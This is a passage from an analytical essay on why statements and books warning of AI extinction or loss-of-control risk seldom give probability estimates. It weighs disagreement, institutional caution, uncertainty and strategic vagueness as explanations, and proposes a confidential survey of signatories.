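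Disagreement among signatories prevents a statement from giving a single figure, but its organisers could still print a range, or each signatory's own estimate beside their name. *Pacing the Frontier* already let people add personal comments. Disagreement also can't explain why Max Tegmark, Stuart Russell and William MacAskill gave no figure in books they each wrote alone.

Institutional caution fits some cases better. Jan Leike gave a range of 10% to 90% in an interview, but the announcement he wrote for OpenAI that year, with only one co-author, had no probability. Anthropic's prospectus has none either, although the company's chief executive gave a news site a figure of 25%. Carlsmith's report gives a probability, but he stated that it wasn't his employer's official view, a disclaimer a cautious institution would want.

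Still, having an employer doesn't stop everyone from giving a figure. Evan Hubinger and Victoria Krakovna both gave one while working at leading AI companies. Paul Christiano gave no number in his 2026 warning, just after he joined OpenAI's board. That looks like caution, but a single case could easily have another cause.

Uncertainty is the best explanation for why Demis Hassabis and Lila Ibrahim declined to go beyond "non-zero", and why Jason Wolfe, who wrote that he didn't know his own probabilities, gave none. It can't be the main reason the joint documents lack probabilities, because many of their signatories have given figures elsewhere. People can also be uncertain and still give an estimate. Hinton gives a number even though he thinks the numbers are wild guesses, and Shane Legg gave a range of 5% to 50%.

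**Strategic vagueness** is the hardest explanation to test because it can explain almost anything. A speaker would have reason to hide a high figure to sound reasonable, or a low one to raise the alarm. Coxon claimed that executives express fear privately and choose milder words for the press. Sam Altman's Senate testimony looks like an example, since he spoke of "significant harm to the world" two weeks before signing a statement about extinction. But Amodei did the opposite of what the table predicts, giving the press a number and using words in his own essays.

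People who raise the alarm publish higher figures than AI researchers typically give in surveys. Of the 15 figures from individuals in the tally, which leaves out Legg's because it dates from 2011, only Scott Aaronson's range starts below 10%, while the median in the surveys was usually 5%. We would expect this if people who raise the alarm withheld low estimates, but people with high estimates are also more likely to issue warnings, so it doesn't show that anyone is hiding low figures.

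**Possibilistic reasoning** explains why RAND's report and papers such as *Gradual Disempowerment* give no probabilities, since they were written to show how a catastrophe could happen. It also fits *Superintelligence*, because Nick Bostrom thought extinction would be so bad that even a small chance of it mattered. It doesn't explain why the International AI Safety Report gives no figures, since that report discusses how likely experts think loss of control is.

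Another explanation is that most people may give a probability only when a conversation turns to one. Individuals would then have more figures on record than documents do, even if nobody were being cautious or strategic. Amodei and Coxon each wrote warnings alone without a number, but each gave a number when talking to journalists. Neither had co-signatories to satisfy in either setting, and Coxon, at least, had no employer to satisfy.

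A survey of the people who signed the 2023 statement could separate some of these explanations. It would ask for each person's probability in confidence, whether they would let the organisers publish it, and whether they would still have signed if the statement had included a range. Those who can't give a figure even in confidence are uncertain, while those who give one but won't let anyone publish it are being cautious or strategic. If most would publish their own figure but refuse to sign a shared range, disagreement is the main obstacle. If most would have agreed to both, the organisers could have included a number.
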